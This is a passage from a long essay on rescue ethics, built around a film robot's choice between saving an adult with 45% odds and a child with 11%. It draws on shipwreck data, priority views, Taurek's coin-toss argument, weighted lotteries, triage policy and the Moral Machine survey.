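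The *Titanic* was an exception. In *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, Elinder and Erixson (2012) examined 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. Women were clearly more likely than men to survive in only two, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, and clearly less likely in eleven. Other researchers had already studied the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*. In the other 16 wrecks, about 18% of women and 35% of men survived, and crew members were more likely to survive than passengers. Children seem to have had the lowest survival rate, although their rate is known for only nine of those 16 ships.

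These figures do not show that the norm is wrong. Most people on a sinking ship are trying to save themselves, and men may have survived more often because they were stronger and could get through crowded, tilting corridors. The robot was in no such danger, so a lifeboat crew choosing whom to pull from the water would be a better comparison. But the record does cast doubt on Spooner's confidence that people reliably put children first when doing so requires sacrifice.

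Orders may have made some difference. The captain called for women and children first on only five of the 18 ships. On the *Titanic*, officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. In the analysis that controlled for the most differences between the wrecks, the order improved women's survival relative to men's by about 10 percentage points, though a simpler test found no clear effect. Elinder and Erixson conclude that the captain's policy mattered more than the men's own moral feelings.

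Putting children in the lifeboats first can also make sense without giving their lives extra weight. If a seat would save almost anyone, and a child left on deck is more likely to drown than an adult, the seat improves the child's chance of survival more. A captain who wanted only to save the most people might therefore load children first. This argument does not apply to Sarah in the river, because her chance of survival was low even with the robot's help.

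## Should the worst off come first?

Someone who gives no weight to Sarah's age might still send the robot to her because she was worse off than Spooner. She was less likely than he was to survive a rescue. But "worse off" has several meanings, and a low chance of being saved may not be the one that matters.

### Who is worst off?

Suppose a hospital can treat only one of three invented patients.

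| Patient | Life so far | Condition today | Chance if untreated | Chance if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita, 70 | Healthy | Barely conscious, in severe pain | 30% | 90% |
| Hugo, 50 | Healthy | Feels well after swallowing a slow poison | 5% | 35% |
| Ines, 14 | Seriously ill since birth | Feverish but alert | 50% | 80% |

Gita is the sickest now. Hugo is the least likely to live, with or without treatment. Ines has had the worst life, and if she dies now, it will also be the shortest. A hospital that wants to treat the worst off first must decide which of these meanings of "worst off" to use before it can choose a patient. If it ranked patients by survival gain instead, it would treat Gita first, because treatment raises her chance of survival by 60 percentage points and raises Hugo's and Ines's by only 30 each.

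Published guidance differs on who counts as worst off. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, gives this status to the young because they have had the least opportunity to live through life's stages. Emanuel and colleagues say the term could mean either the sickest or the youngest, but they would favour either group only when doing so also maximizes benefits. *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs* suggests it could also mean those who will be in the worst health without treatment.

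Herlitz (2018), in *Health, priority to the worse off, and time*, argues that it is implausible to judge how well off people are only by their lives as a whole, and that their present and future condition matters too. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit describes a case where these considerations conflict. One programme would treat a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich, and another would pay for seaside holidays for the same number of poor people. The treatment brings little relief, so the holidays would do more good, and they would go to people with worse lives. Parfit does not find it absurd to relieve the pain first, even though this would give a smaller benefit to people who are better off overall.

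In the river, the lifetime meaning gives Sarah priority, because she would have had 10 years of life if she had drowned, compared with Spooner's 35. The other meanings barely distinguish them, since both were in sinking cars and would have drowned without help. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* defines the worse off as those who would be worse off without the intervention. By that standard, the two were equally badly off in terms of survival.

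Sarah's 11% was her chance of surviving with help. It measures how much the robot could do for her, not how badly she needed help. If rescuers gave priority to people with a low chance of surviving with help, they would start with whoever they were least able to save, and someone with a 1% chance would come before Sarah.

### The priority view

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the disabled child special treatment, while moving to the suburbs would let the healthy child flourish. Parfit rates how well off the children would be, giving the healthy child 20 and the disabled child 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburbs. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 to 30, but Nagel thought it was more urgent to help the disabled child.

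Parfit's "priority view" is one explanation of this judgment: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." It supports moving to the city only if one unit of benefit to the disabled child matters more than five units to the healthy one. Parfit offers no formula for weighing such benefits and says people must use their judgment.

People who value equality for its own sake might also choose the city, but their reason would be the gap between the children. On the priority view, that gap doesn't matter in itself. Parfit compares being badly off to being at high altitude, where people would find it just as hard to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. Valuing equality in itself has the awkward implication that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, which the priority view avoids.

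Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom already favour the badly off by paying more for the same health gain when the patient's illness is severe, according to Juth, Gustavsson and Sandman (2025), in *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare*. They argue that the priority view justifies this better than equality does. If severity depended on comparisons with other people, a sick man's illness would become less severe whenever his neighbours fell ill. *Adaptation and illness severity* explains that Norway measures severity by how many good years of life a patient stands to lose. Sarah would count as worse off than Spooner by that measure.

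Some philosophers reject giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, argues that equal benefits add equal value whoever receives them. One premise is that an outcome is better if it has higher total and average well-being and no more inequality. A supporter of the priority view could dispute that premise because it leaves out how badly off the beneficiaries are.

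### The Rule of Rescue

In 1986, the bioethicist Albert Jonsen used the term "Rule of Rescue" for the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. He had helped assess a life-saving technology that seemed poor value for money, but the group could not bring itself to reject it.

*The rule of rescue* (2003) notes that this impulse conflicts with cost-effectiveness because it favours identifiable people over "statistical lives", the people who will die but whom nobody can yet name. Suppose that rescuing one trapped climber costs as much as ambulances that would prevent three deaths over the next year. Paying for the rescue instead of the ambulances then leads to two more deaths overall. Each of those three people matters as much as the climber, although no one will ever know which deaths the ambulances would have prevented.

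The same conflict arises over medicines. *Reassessing onco-exceptionalism* reports that supporters of paying more for new cancer immunotherapies cite both the severity of the illness and the Rule of Rescue. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, adds that people are more eager to help identified individuals, and that this also affects vaccination decisions.

A health service could limit the cost by choosing its equipment on cost-effectiveness and then letting doctors use it for whoever is in front of them. But this doesn't settle whether the impulse to rescue has any moral merit. It also doesn't help the robot choose between the cars, because Spooner and Sarah were both identifiable people in mortal danger.

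### When each extra point of chance counts for less

Early discussions of the priority view mostly left out risk, as McCarthy notes, but rescuers can usually only improve people's chances. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, imagines a doctor who can add ten percentage points to one of two men's chances of surviving the year. Ahmed has a 50% chance and Bogart has about 67%, and they are alike in every other relevant way. On standard versions of the priority view, helping either man is equally good, because these versions give extra weight according to how well off people end up, and the two men would be equally well off if they survived. Stefánsson thinks the doctor should help Ahmed, who is more likely to die.

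Stefánsson generalizes this in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, proposing that each extra point of survival chance usually has less moral value the higher the person's chance already is, just as an eleventh pair of shoes is worth less to someone than a first.

Stefánsson illustrates the idea by using the square root of a person's chance of survival as its value. A 25% chance is then worth 0.5 and certain survival is worth 1, so the first 25 percentage points are worth as much as the other 75.

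In one of Stefánsson's cases, two patients will die without a kidney, but only one kidney is available and there is no reason to favour either patient. If one of them is given the kidney without a draw, their chances are 100% and 0%, which have a total value of 1. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance, worth 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The coin toss is therefore better, even though one patient dies either way.

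The same measure gives some support to the Rule of Rescue. Suppose a collapsed mine has trapped a miner who will die unless rescuers reach him. The rescue would use up money that could raise the survival chances of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point each. Either choice saves about one life on average. If the other miners' chances would rise from 80% to 81%, the difference in square roots is about 0.0056 for each miner, or 0.56 for all 100. Saving the trapped miner is worth 1, so he comes first.

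This priority has a limit. With 180 miners instead of 100, the safety measures would be worth slightly more than the rescue, so the trapped miner outweighs at most about 1.8 expected lives. If the others had only a 50% chance of survival to begin with, 143 of them would be enough to favor the safety measures. Stefánsson welcomes this lower threshold, because a poor country where most people face high risks should not spend as freely on identified patients as a rich one.

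Other defences of rescuing the miner go to extremes that Stefánsson wants to avoid. Norman Daniels would use the concentration of risk on one person only to break ties. Johann Frick compares the miners' claims one at a time, so the trapped miner's claim stays the strongest even against ten million miners who could each be made ten percentage points safer. He accepts that other reasons could outweigh the claim in such a case. The square root favours the safety measures without an additional principle, since it makes them more than 500,000 times as valuable as the rescue.

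### Objections to Stefánsson's account

Nir Eyal imagines someone at a British power station during the Blitz. A lit street lamp makes one house a target. Switching it off would be costly and would only move the bombs to some other house at random. Stefánsson's account still gives a reason to switch it off, because the people in the lit house have much worse chances than everyone else. Stefánsson admits that this may seem counterintuitive, but replies that people who give priority to the badly off already accept some sacrifice for a fairer distribution.

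A similar objection concerns two vaccines that would each kill one child. One would kill a known child with a rare mutation, and the other would kill a child at random. The account favours the random vaccine even if it costs somewhat more, which looks like paying to remain ignorant of who will die. Stefánsson answers that the extra money gives every child a high objective chance of survival. If an oracle later offered to name the victim, there could be good reasons to accept, such as making the rest of that child's life as good as possible.

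A harder case is the choice between almost certainly saving one doomed person and giving each of a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance of survival. Both save about one life on average, but the account implies that helping the million is better. Stefánsson replies that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people, and that anyone who disagrees could combine the account with limits on adding up small benefits.

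The square root makes this problem much worse. A one-in-a-million chance is worth 0.001, so giving that chance to 1,001 people would outrank saving one person for certain, though it would save only about a thousandth of a life on average. The square root is a useful illustration, but nobody should program a rescue robot with it without changing how it treats very small chances.

The last objection concerns a case in which rescuers can reach only one of two lifeboats, one carrying four people and the other carrying one. Valuing each person's chance by its square root favors a lottery that gives the four a 94% chance and the one a 6% chance, so rescuers would accept some risk of losing four people to save one. Stefánsson suggests that the value of extra chance might start rising again close to certainty, which would reduce the risk that rescuers should accept. The drawback is that raising someone's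 chance from 99% to 100% could then matter more than raising another person's from 59% to 60%.

### Does a fixed gain have a fixed value?

Stefánsson's account conflicts with Chappell's reply to Weyma Lübbe about the 60-year-old and the 20-year-old. Treatment would raise the 60-year-old's chance of survival from 0% to 70% and the 20-year-old's from 70% to 100%. In Verfassungsblog's *Corona Triage* (2020), Lübbe points out that traditional triage would treat the 60-year-old first, because that patient will die without care but has a good prognosis with it. Lübbe objects that counting life-years would force doctors to abandon what they have learned about medical need.

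Chappell's principle is that a gain of 30 percentage points in the chance of survival is worth the same to a person whatever their starting chance. In *"Lives" are the Wrong Measure*, Chappell suggests that people resist this because they sort chances into "no chance", "unlikely", "likely" and "certain" and overvalue any gain that crosses a boundary. For example, a rise from 45% to 75% seems especially important because it turns likely death into likely survival.

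On Stefánsson's account, a gain that starts from zero matters more. With square roots, treating the 60-year-old is worth 0.84 and treating the 20-year-old 0.16. Multiplying these values by the 20 and 60 years that the patients respectively stand to gain still favours the older patient, by 16.7 to 9.8, although ordinary expected life-years favour the younger.

Chappell's principle is very plausible when only one person is involved. Suppose Ann must choose between two treatments. The first is equally likely to give her a 39% or a 60% chance of survival, and the second is equally likely to give her a 30% or a 70% chance. Her overall chance is 49.5% with the first and 50% with the second, but the first scores higher if we average the square roots of the possible chances. If 1,000 patients like Ann chose the first treatment over the second, about five more of them would die, and nobody else would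 benefit.

Stefánsson suggests that avoiding a very low chance might be better for Ann, which is hard to believe if her aim is to live. A better defence, which Stefánsson also allows for, is to apply the account only when people compete for help. One can then agree with Chappell that ten points are worth as much to Bogart as to Ahmed and still think Ahmed has the stronger claim to them.

When the gains are equal, helping Ahmed saves as many lives on average as helping Bogart. But if the doctor could add 11 percentage points to Bogart's chance of survival or ten to Ahmed's, taking square roots would still favour Ahmed. That choice is harder to defend, because on average one more person would die for every 100 times it was made.

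### Square roots in the river

Without help, neither Spooner nor Sarah had any chance of survival. With help, his chance would be worth √0.45, or 0.67, and hers √0.11, or 0.33. A direct choice therefore still favours Spooner, but by about 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

A lottery can do better on this measure. If the robot goes to Spooner with probability *q*, his overall chance of survival is 0.45*q* and Sarah's is 0.11(1 − *q*). The sum of their square roots is highest when *q*/(1 − *q*) = 0.45/0.11, so *q* is about 80%.

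| Robot's policy | Spooner's chance | Sarah's chance | Expected survivors | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always help Spooner | 45% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Always help Sarah | 0% | 11% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Toss a coin | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Help Spooner 80% of the time | 36% | 2.2% | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The 80–20 lottery would save about seven fewer people per 100 crashes than always helping Spooner, but it would give Sarah a 2.2% chance of survival.

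Spooner wins the direct choice under any way of valuing chances that always counts a higher chance as worth more, provided nothing else separates him from Sarah, because both start at zero and help would raise his chance more. A patient with low odds also has only a weak claim when treatment can do little to improve them. If chances are valued by their square roots, raising one patient's chance from 1% to 2% is worth 0.04, while raising another's from 40% to 60% is worth 0.14.

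Sarah's claim would be much stronger if Spooner had some chance of escaping by himself. Using square roots, the robot would save her instead once that chance passed about 11.5%, compared with 34% if it maximized expected survival.

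## Should everyone get an equal chance instead?

Even the 80–20 lottery favours Spooner heavily. Someone who thinks the two had equal claims to rescue might say the robot should have tossed a coin. The best-known argument for a coin toss is in Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977).

### David and the five

Taurek imagines owning the scarce drug from Foot's example, which can save either five people or a sixth, David. Most people think Taurek must save the five because five deaths are worse than one. He gives three arguments against this view.

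He first supposes that David is a friend and the other five are strangers. Many people think he may then give David the whole dose. But if the badness of five deaths created a duty to save the five, merely liking David could not cancel it, just as it could not cancel a contract to deliver the drug to them. So people must either say it is wrong to save the friend or deny that there is a duty to save the five.

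Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David. If someone urged David to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one, David could ask, "Worse for whom?" He violates nobody's rights by keeping it. Taurek argues that if David may save himself, anyone else with no special obligation to the five may save him too.

The third argument is about what makes a death bad. Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than one equally valuable object, because five are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and none of the five people would lose more than David. Since he has equal concern for all six, he would toss a coin to decide whether to save David or the five, and he would do the same with fifty people against one.

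The first two arguments share a weakness. Taurek admits that his reasoning would let a bystander save one person's arm instead of another's life, because the owner of the arm could permissibly choose to keep it. Starting from this case, Parfit argues that a bystander, who loses nothing either way, cannot use the owner's excuse. Losing a friend is a huge sacrifice, though, which could explain why someone may save David if he is a friend but not if he is a stranger. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, the philosopher Rob Lawlor adds that an act can be permissible without being the best one, so even if Taurek may save David, it might be better to save the five.

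That leaves the third argument to carry most of the weight.

### Must the rescuer toss a coin?

Many philosophers, Lawlor among them, took Taurek to mean that a rescuer ought to toss a coin. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, argues that they misread him. Taurek writes that he "would" toss a coin, and elsewhere he separates what he would do from what morality demands. His arguments support only the conclusion that a rescuer may save either group. Taurek does not object to someone saving David out of friendship, even though this gives the five no chance.

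Doggett thinks Taurek would rule out some ways of choosing, such as saving the richest or the cleverest, but that a rescuer can avoid those without tossing a coin. According to Kamm, another philosopher in this debate, a conflict among Taurek's own children got him interested in the problem. Doggett points out that a father who settles such a conflict with "eeny, meeny, miny, moe" has done nothing wrong. In *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, Lang and Lawlor (2016) also read Taurek as permitting but not requiring the coin toss, so Lawlor seems to have changed his mind.

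This reading fits the text better, but it makes Taurek less useful to anyone programming a robot. If a rescuer may save either person, a robot could go to Spooner every time, provided its reason for choosing him was not insulting. Taurek might think survival odds were an insulting reason if Sarah knew in advance that they would always count against her. He says islanders who know the rescue boat will always go to the larger group have the same complaint as workers with low IQs under a policy that favours high IQs.

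### Kamm's reply

Frances Kamm tried to show that numbers matter by swapping one person for another. In her argument, a rescuer can save either one stranger, A, or two others, B and C. It is worse if B and C both die than if only B dies, and A's death would be just as bad as B's. So it is worse if B and C die than if A dies, and the rescuer should save B and C.

Lawlor, who reports this argument, expects a stalemate because Taurek can reject its first premise. If B is going to die anyway, Taurek would save C, but only because that is better for C. He doesn't have to accept that two deaths are worse than one in any sense beyond being worse for C.

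Lawlor also objects to this response. Taurek says that calling an outcome worse, without saying for whom, means that people ought to prefer the alternative and have a moral shortcoming if they do not. Someone who would rather B and C both died than B alone surely has a moral shortcoming, so by Taurek's own account the two deaths are worse.

Taurek can still reply to Kamm. When B dies either way, saving C makes nobody worse off, so nobody has a reason to object. But once A takes B's place, saving B and C means letting A die, which gives A a reason to object. Kamm's swap works only if each death adds a fixed amount of badness to a total, and Taurek denies that it does.

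Lang and Lawlor instead argue that Taurek's objection to adding up deaths also applies to equal chances. He objects that no single person suffers five deaths, but no single person experiences a fair distribution of chances either. Someone with a 50% chance of rescue would rather have 100%, and can see that 50% is fair only by comparing it with what others get. If Taurek can consider everyone together to check that their chances are equal, he can also do so to see that more of them could live.

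They compare this to making six promises to six people and then finding that you can keep either five of the promises or one. You can see a reason to keep the five without imagining that they were all made to a single person.

This answers Taurek's question about whom a larger number of survivors is better for, namely each of the extra people who survive. It does not quite show that he contradicts himself, since we can compare people's chances without adding up their losses.

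### 10% against 20%

Taurek's rescuer is certain to save whomever he chooses, but Lawlor considers a case where success is uncertain. A swimmer can try to save Smith, with a 10% chance of success, or Jones, with a 20% chance, but not both. Taurek's reasoning still seems to apply. Trying to save Jones is better for Jones, trying to save Smith is better for Smith, and neither is better overall, so the swimmer should toss a coin, although the common-sense choice is to swim to Jones.

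Lawlor thinks both answers are too simple and changes the odds to show why. A coin toss seems reasonable if Smith's chance is 19.9% and Jones's is 20%, but absurd if Smith's is 0.01% and Jones's is 99.99%. Yet Taurek's reasoning leads to a coin toss in both cases, and following the common-sense rule means choosing Jones in both. The table adds the river case and shows what a coin toss would achieve.

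| Lower odds | Higher odds | Survival chance a coin toss gives the person with lower odds | Extra deaths in 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 20% | 9.95% | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 500 |
| 11% (Sarah) | 45% (Spooner) | 5.5% | 1,700 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.005% | 4,999 |

Lawlor's explanation is that a successful rescue has value and so does giving each person a chance. Giving Smith a chance matters more than a tiny improvement in the odds of success when the odds are almost equal, but success matters far more when they are as lopsided as in the last row. Standard cost-effectiveness analysis gives fair chances no value in themselves, as *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) notes, so it always favors the better outcome, however small the improvement.

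Lawlor does not say how much a chance is worth compared with a life, so this view does not settle what the robot should do. Somebody who cares only about saving lives can also explain why a coin toss seems reasonable at 19.9% against 20%. It would lose one life in 2,000 choices, and people may not mind so small a loss. Lawlor allows for such explanations. To show that a chance has value of its own, one would need a case where many people still favour the coin toss when it loses a noticeable number of lives.

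### Bricks on the swimmer's feet

If equal chances of survival matter, tossing a coin between Smith and Jones isn't enough, because it gives Smith a 5% chance and Jones 10%. The swimmer could even this out by tying bricks to his feet whenever the coin sends him to Jones, which would cut his chance of saving Jones from 20% to 10%. Both men would then have a 5% chance overall.

This is absurd, since the bricks hurt Jones and do nothing for Smith. Philosophers call this kind of argument a levelling-down objection, because the equality comes only from making someone worse off. Lawlor replies that Taurek was answering a question about one situation, not proposing that everyone should always get an equal chance. On this reading, the swimmer can toss a coin to decide whom to try to save and then do his best to save that person.

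That reply rules out the bricks, but the swimmer could also equalize the men's chances by going to Smith two times out of three, which would give each man a chance of about 6.7%. Unlike the bricks, this helps Smith. But as Davies discusses, it is still perverse because the worse someone's odds are, the more often the rescuer must choose them. If Smith's odds were 0.01% and the other man's were 99.99%, the swimmer would have to go to Smith 9,999 times in 10,000. He would save about two people in 10,000 attempts, when always going to the other man would save nearly 10,000.

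People who favor equal chances should therefore mean an equal chance of being chosen, not of surviving. The table compares four procedures over 100 crashes like the one in the film.

| Procedure | Spooner's chance | Sarah's chance | Survivors in 100 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that equalizes survival | 8.8% | 8.8% | 18 |
| Coin toss | 22.5% | 5.5% | 28 |
| Lottery weighted by odds | 36% | 2.2% | 38 |
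| Always choose the better odds | 45% | 0% | 45 |

The weighted lottery makes each person's chance of being chosen proportional to their odds of survival. This is the same 80–20 lottery that came from taking square roots, but the reason for it is simpler.

If two people would die without help, and their odds of surviving with it are *p* and a smaller *q*, this lottery saves an average of *q*(*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*) fewer lives than choosing the person with the better odds. The difference is small when *q* is tiny, because the lottery rarely picks that person, and when *q* is close to *p*, because the choice makes little difference to the expected number of lives saved. The lottery never loses more than about 17% of the lives that choosing the better odds would save, while a coin toss can lose almost half.

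### One ticket each

The philosopher Jens Timmermann has proposed a lottery that gives larger groups better odds without adding up lives. Saunders (2018), in *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, explains the idea with 100 ml of vaccine and three people. Alpha needs all of it, while Beta and Gamma need 50 ml each. The doctor draws one of the three names from a hat. If it is Alpha's, she gets the vaccine. If it is Beta's or Gamma's, enough is left to treat the other as well.

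Alpha therefore has a one-in-three chance of treatment, and Beta and Gamma each have a two-in-three chance. The doctor treats about 1.67 people on average with the lottery, 1.5 with a coin toss between Alpha and the pair, and two by always treating the pair. Everyone starts with one ticket, and Beta and Gamma do better only because each can benefit from the other's. Throwing away the spare vaccine to prevent this would help nobody.

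Saunders argues that treating people impartially does not always mean giving them equal chances. Putting a vaccine worker first, for example, might increase production enough to improve everyone else's chances too. Saunders had defended weighted lotteries in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases* (2009) against objections from the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Iwao Hirose. *Can contractualism really avoid aggregation?* reaches a similar view from contractualism, the theory that a moral principle must be one nobody could reasonably reject. The paper holds that somebody could reasonably reject both a coin toss and a rule of always saving the majority.

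Others object to weighted lotteries. Bradley rejects both Timmermann's lottery and the coin toss, and concludes that rescuers should save the greater number. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that a lottery weighted by group size fails to treat each person with equal respect. Lawlor is more sympathetic, but asks what happens if a lottery between one person and a million picks the one. The rescuer would have to either let a million people die or ignore the result, which would make the lottery pointless.

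In the river case, Timmermann's reasoning supports a coin toss rather than an 80–20 lottery, because Spooner and Sarah are one person each and would get one ticket each. To justify the 80–20 split, someone would have to argue that Sarah's claim to rescue is only about a quarter as strong as Spooner's because her odds of survival are about a quarter of his. Miller Tate, who thinks both have the same interest in surviving, would reject that argument. Someone who accepts it might wonder why a lottery should ever let the weaker claim win.

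### What is a chance worth?

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning sees no convincing reason why a rescuer would have a duty to draw lots, even when two people have equal odds. One popular argument for such a duty is that a rescuer who cannot save both people can at least give each a chance, which is a share of the good they need. Henning thinks this argument misunderstands what a chance is.

In Henning's example, a host has one can of food for several hungry people. If the host offers everyone a can opener before deciding who gets the can, each person should accept, since the opener will be useful if they win. But it does nothing for those who lose. Henning uses the example to show that something can be worth having within a procedure without being a reason to prefer that procedure. He doesn't claim that chances are exactly like can openers.

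Suppose Nadia and a stranger both need rescue. The rescuer will either hold a fair lottery or save whoever's name is on a slip written earlier. Nadia doesn't know whose name it is and thinks both are equally likely. Her chance of survival is 50% either way, so she has no reason to give up anything for the lottery. If she thought her own name was even slightly more likely to be on the slip, she should hope the rescuer uses the slip. Counting her 50% chance of survival and then adding something for having had a chance would count the same thing twice.

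Henning argues convincingly that having had a chance in a lottery does not compensate the person who loses. But a lottery can still prevent bias. If hospital staff chose whom to save, they might favor people like themselves, so a patient could reasonably prefer a lottery. Henning accepts that lotteries have practical advantages and objects only to treating them as a moral duty.

Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that doctors should usually give treatment directly to the patient with the strongest claim. People whose lives are equally valuable may still have unequal claims to a treatment, for instance because one needs it more or would benefit more. A lottery also does not free doctors from responsibility, because they have to decide to hold one.

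Some supporters of lotteries say that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. They argue that if two claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, it is unfair to give the weaker one no chance. Fumagalli replies that they assume what they need to prove. On other views of fairness, the stronger claim should win, as long as doctors can reliably tell which one it is.

Fumagalli's practical objection to weighted lotteries is stronger. To choose directly, doctors need to know only whose claim is strongest, but to weight a lottery they also need to know how much stronger it is. Survival predictors are often worse at estimating that difference than at ranking patients. Suppose a predictor ranked Spooner and Sarah correctly but gave him a 90% chance and her 80%. A lottery weighted by those figures would choose Spooner only 53% of the time and save about 29 people per 100 crashes,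 hardly more than a coin toss would. Always choosing the person with the higher figure would still save 45.

### Equal selection for disabled patients

People whose odds are usually poor see the drawbacks of an equal chance differently. Davies likens some disabled patients to Taurek's southern islanders and looks at what their advocates asked for during COVID-19. The American Association of People with Disabilities asked Congress to prohibit rationing by relative survival odds among patients likely to benefit from treatment, but accepted that hospitals had no obligation to provide futile care.

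Davies reads this as a demand for equal chances of selection, since equal chances of survival would perversely favour the patients least likely to live. But the demand can't apply to every case, because nobody thinks a rescue that is certain to fail deserves the same chance of selection as one that might succeed. So survival odds must matter when they are very low and stop mattering above some threshold, and it is not obvious why.

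Davies looks for a reason in the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect". Rawls had held that people count as moral equals because each has certain mental capacities to a sufficient degree, and having more of them doesn't make anyone more of a person. Carter adds that it would be undignified to examine people's capacities in detail once they have enough. Davies suggests treating survival odds similarly, so that if a patient has a real chance of benefiting from intensive care, the hospital should not examine the odds any more closely.

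Hospitals already ignore many facts that predict survival. Davies thinks it would be wrong to exclude poor patients from intensive care to save more lives, even if they were much less likely to survive it. This example is powerful, but it may depend on using poverty as a proxy for survival odds. A hospital that assessed each patient's lungs and kidneys would not need to ask about income, and people who object to ranking patients by poverty may not object to ranking them by organ failure.

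Persad, Michelle Mello and Douglas White give another reason why ignoring prognosis would hurt disabled patients. A hospital would have to treat someone with weeks to live because of pancreatic cancer the same as a blind patient with an excellent prognosis. Davies replies that a ventilator would seldom be worthwhile for the cancer patient anyway, so few such conflicts would arise.

The hardest question is how many lives we may lose for the sake of this kind of respect. Davies says the loss of life might be too great if hospitals were overwhelmed or if deaths were ten times higher than expected, but that it is not enough to point out that more people would die. Patients turned away because of poor odds would die as well. In the river example, 100 crashes involve 200 people. Choosing by the better odds would leave 155 of them dead, and a coin toss would leave 172 dead. The coin toss would therefore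 raise deaths by only 11%, far short of tenfold, but it would cut the number of survivors by 38%, from 45 to 28.

Death is equally serious for the people on both sides, as Davies says. But unless Taurek is right that numbers do not count, it matters that one side has 17 more people.

### Breaking ties

Tossing a coin between two people with exactly the same odds loses no lives on average, so lotteries are least controversial as tie-breakers. But Fumagalli points out that exact ties hardly ever happen, and that the slightest change in either patient's condition ends them. Hospitals could use lotteries much more often for rough ties, where staff cannot tell which claim is stronger, but Fumagalli complains that supporters of lotteries rarely say how close two claims must be to count as tied.

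A fixed threshold resolves that complaint but creates a problem when there are more than two patients. Suppose a hospital draws lots whenever two patients' odds are within ten percentage points, and three patients have odds of 45%, 38% and 31%. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first has priority over the third. Software would need another rule, such as limiting the draw to patients within ten points of the best odds. That rule would exclude the third patient, even though the third is as close to the second as the second is to the first.

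Hospitals could instead break ties by another factor, such as age or occupation. In *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023) object that a factor worth considering should count from the start, and that lotteries should settle any remaining ties. Their objection is persuasive for factors that matter a lot. If youth matters at all, it is strange for it to decide between two patients who each have a 45% chance of survival but count for nothing when one has a 45% chance and the other 44%.

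In 2020, Pennsylvania hospitals did not have enough of the antiviral drug remdesivir for all their COVID-19 patients. The state recommended a weighted lottery, rather than using chance only to break ties. Essential workers and people from deprived neighbourhoods had better odds of winning, while people likely to die of another illness within about a year had worse odds. A lottery was easier to accept here than it would be for ventilators, because missing out on remdesivir did not mean that a patient would die. The drug sped up recovery, but trials had not clearly shown that it prevented deaths. Choosing patients by chance could also help doctors learn how well the drug worked, by comparing winners with losers who had the same odds.

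Drawing lots is a much older practice at sea. In 1841 the *William Brown*, sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia, hit an iceberg and sank. Its crew feared that their overcrowded longboat would sink too, and threw more than a dozen passengers, but no sailors, overboard. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a Philadelphia jury convicted one of the sailors, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter. The judge had told the jury that sailors who were not needed to work the boat had no more right to stay in it than passengers did, and that drawing lots was the fairest way to choose among people in the same position.

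The case shows why people might want a lottery even if a chance is worth nothing in itself. The sailors choosing who would die were also deciding whether to include themselves, and they all survived. But the case does not show that a robot must draw lots before a rescue, because the sailors were killing people and the robot would be choosing whom to help.

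## What do people choose in surveys?

Spooner says a human being would have known that 11% was enough. That is partly a claim about what other people believe, and researchers have asked millions of people to make similar choices. Most of the evidence comes from imaginary car crashes, where somebody dies because of the direction the car takes. In a smaller group of surveys, researchers ask how hospitals should share out scarce treatment, which is closer to the robot's choice in the river.

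### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest survey of this kind, a website that went online in June 2016. The site showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors looked at drawings of the two outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. They made 39.6 million decisions, in ten languages and from 233 countries and territories.

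Each group had between one and five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were split evenly among species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The site also randomly varied who would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Millions of answers allowed the researchers to estimate how much each factor affected people's choices on average.

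The estimate for age is 0.49, the probability that visitors spared the younger characters minus the probability that they spared the older ones. Because sparing one group meant killing the other, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the estimates for all nine factors. Only the preferences for humans over pets (0.58) and for more lives over fewer (0.51) were stronger than the preference for the young. Visitors also favoured people who were crossing legally and people of higher status (0.35 each). Their preferences for fit people (0.16) and women (0.12) were much weaker.

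The figure for age overstates the case for saving Sarah, because visitors were unusually ready to sacrifice old people. They spared old men and old women less often than any other characters except dogs, criminals and cats. When characters appeared alone, visitors spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man or woman. Visitors therefore seem to have favored the young as well as disfavored the old, and only the preference for the young counts against Spooner.

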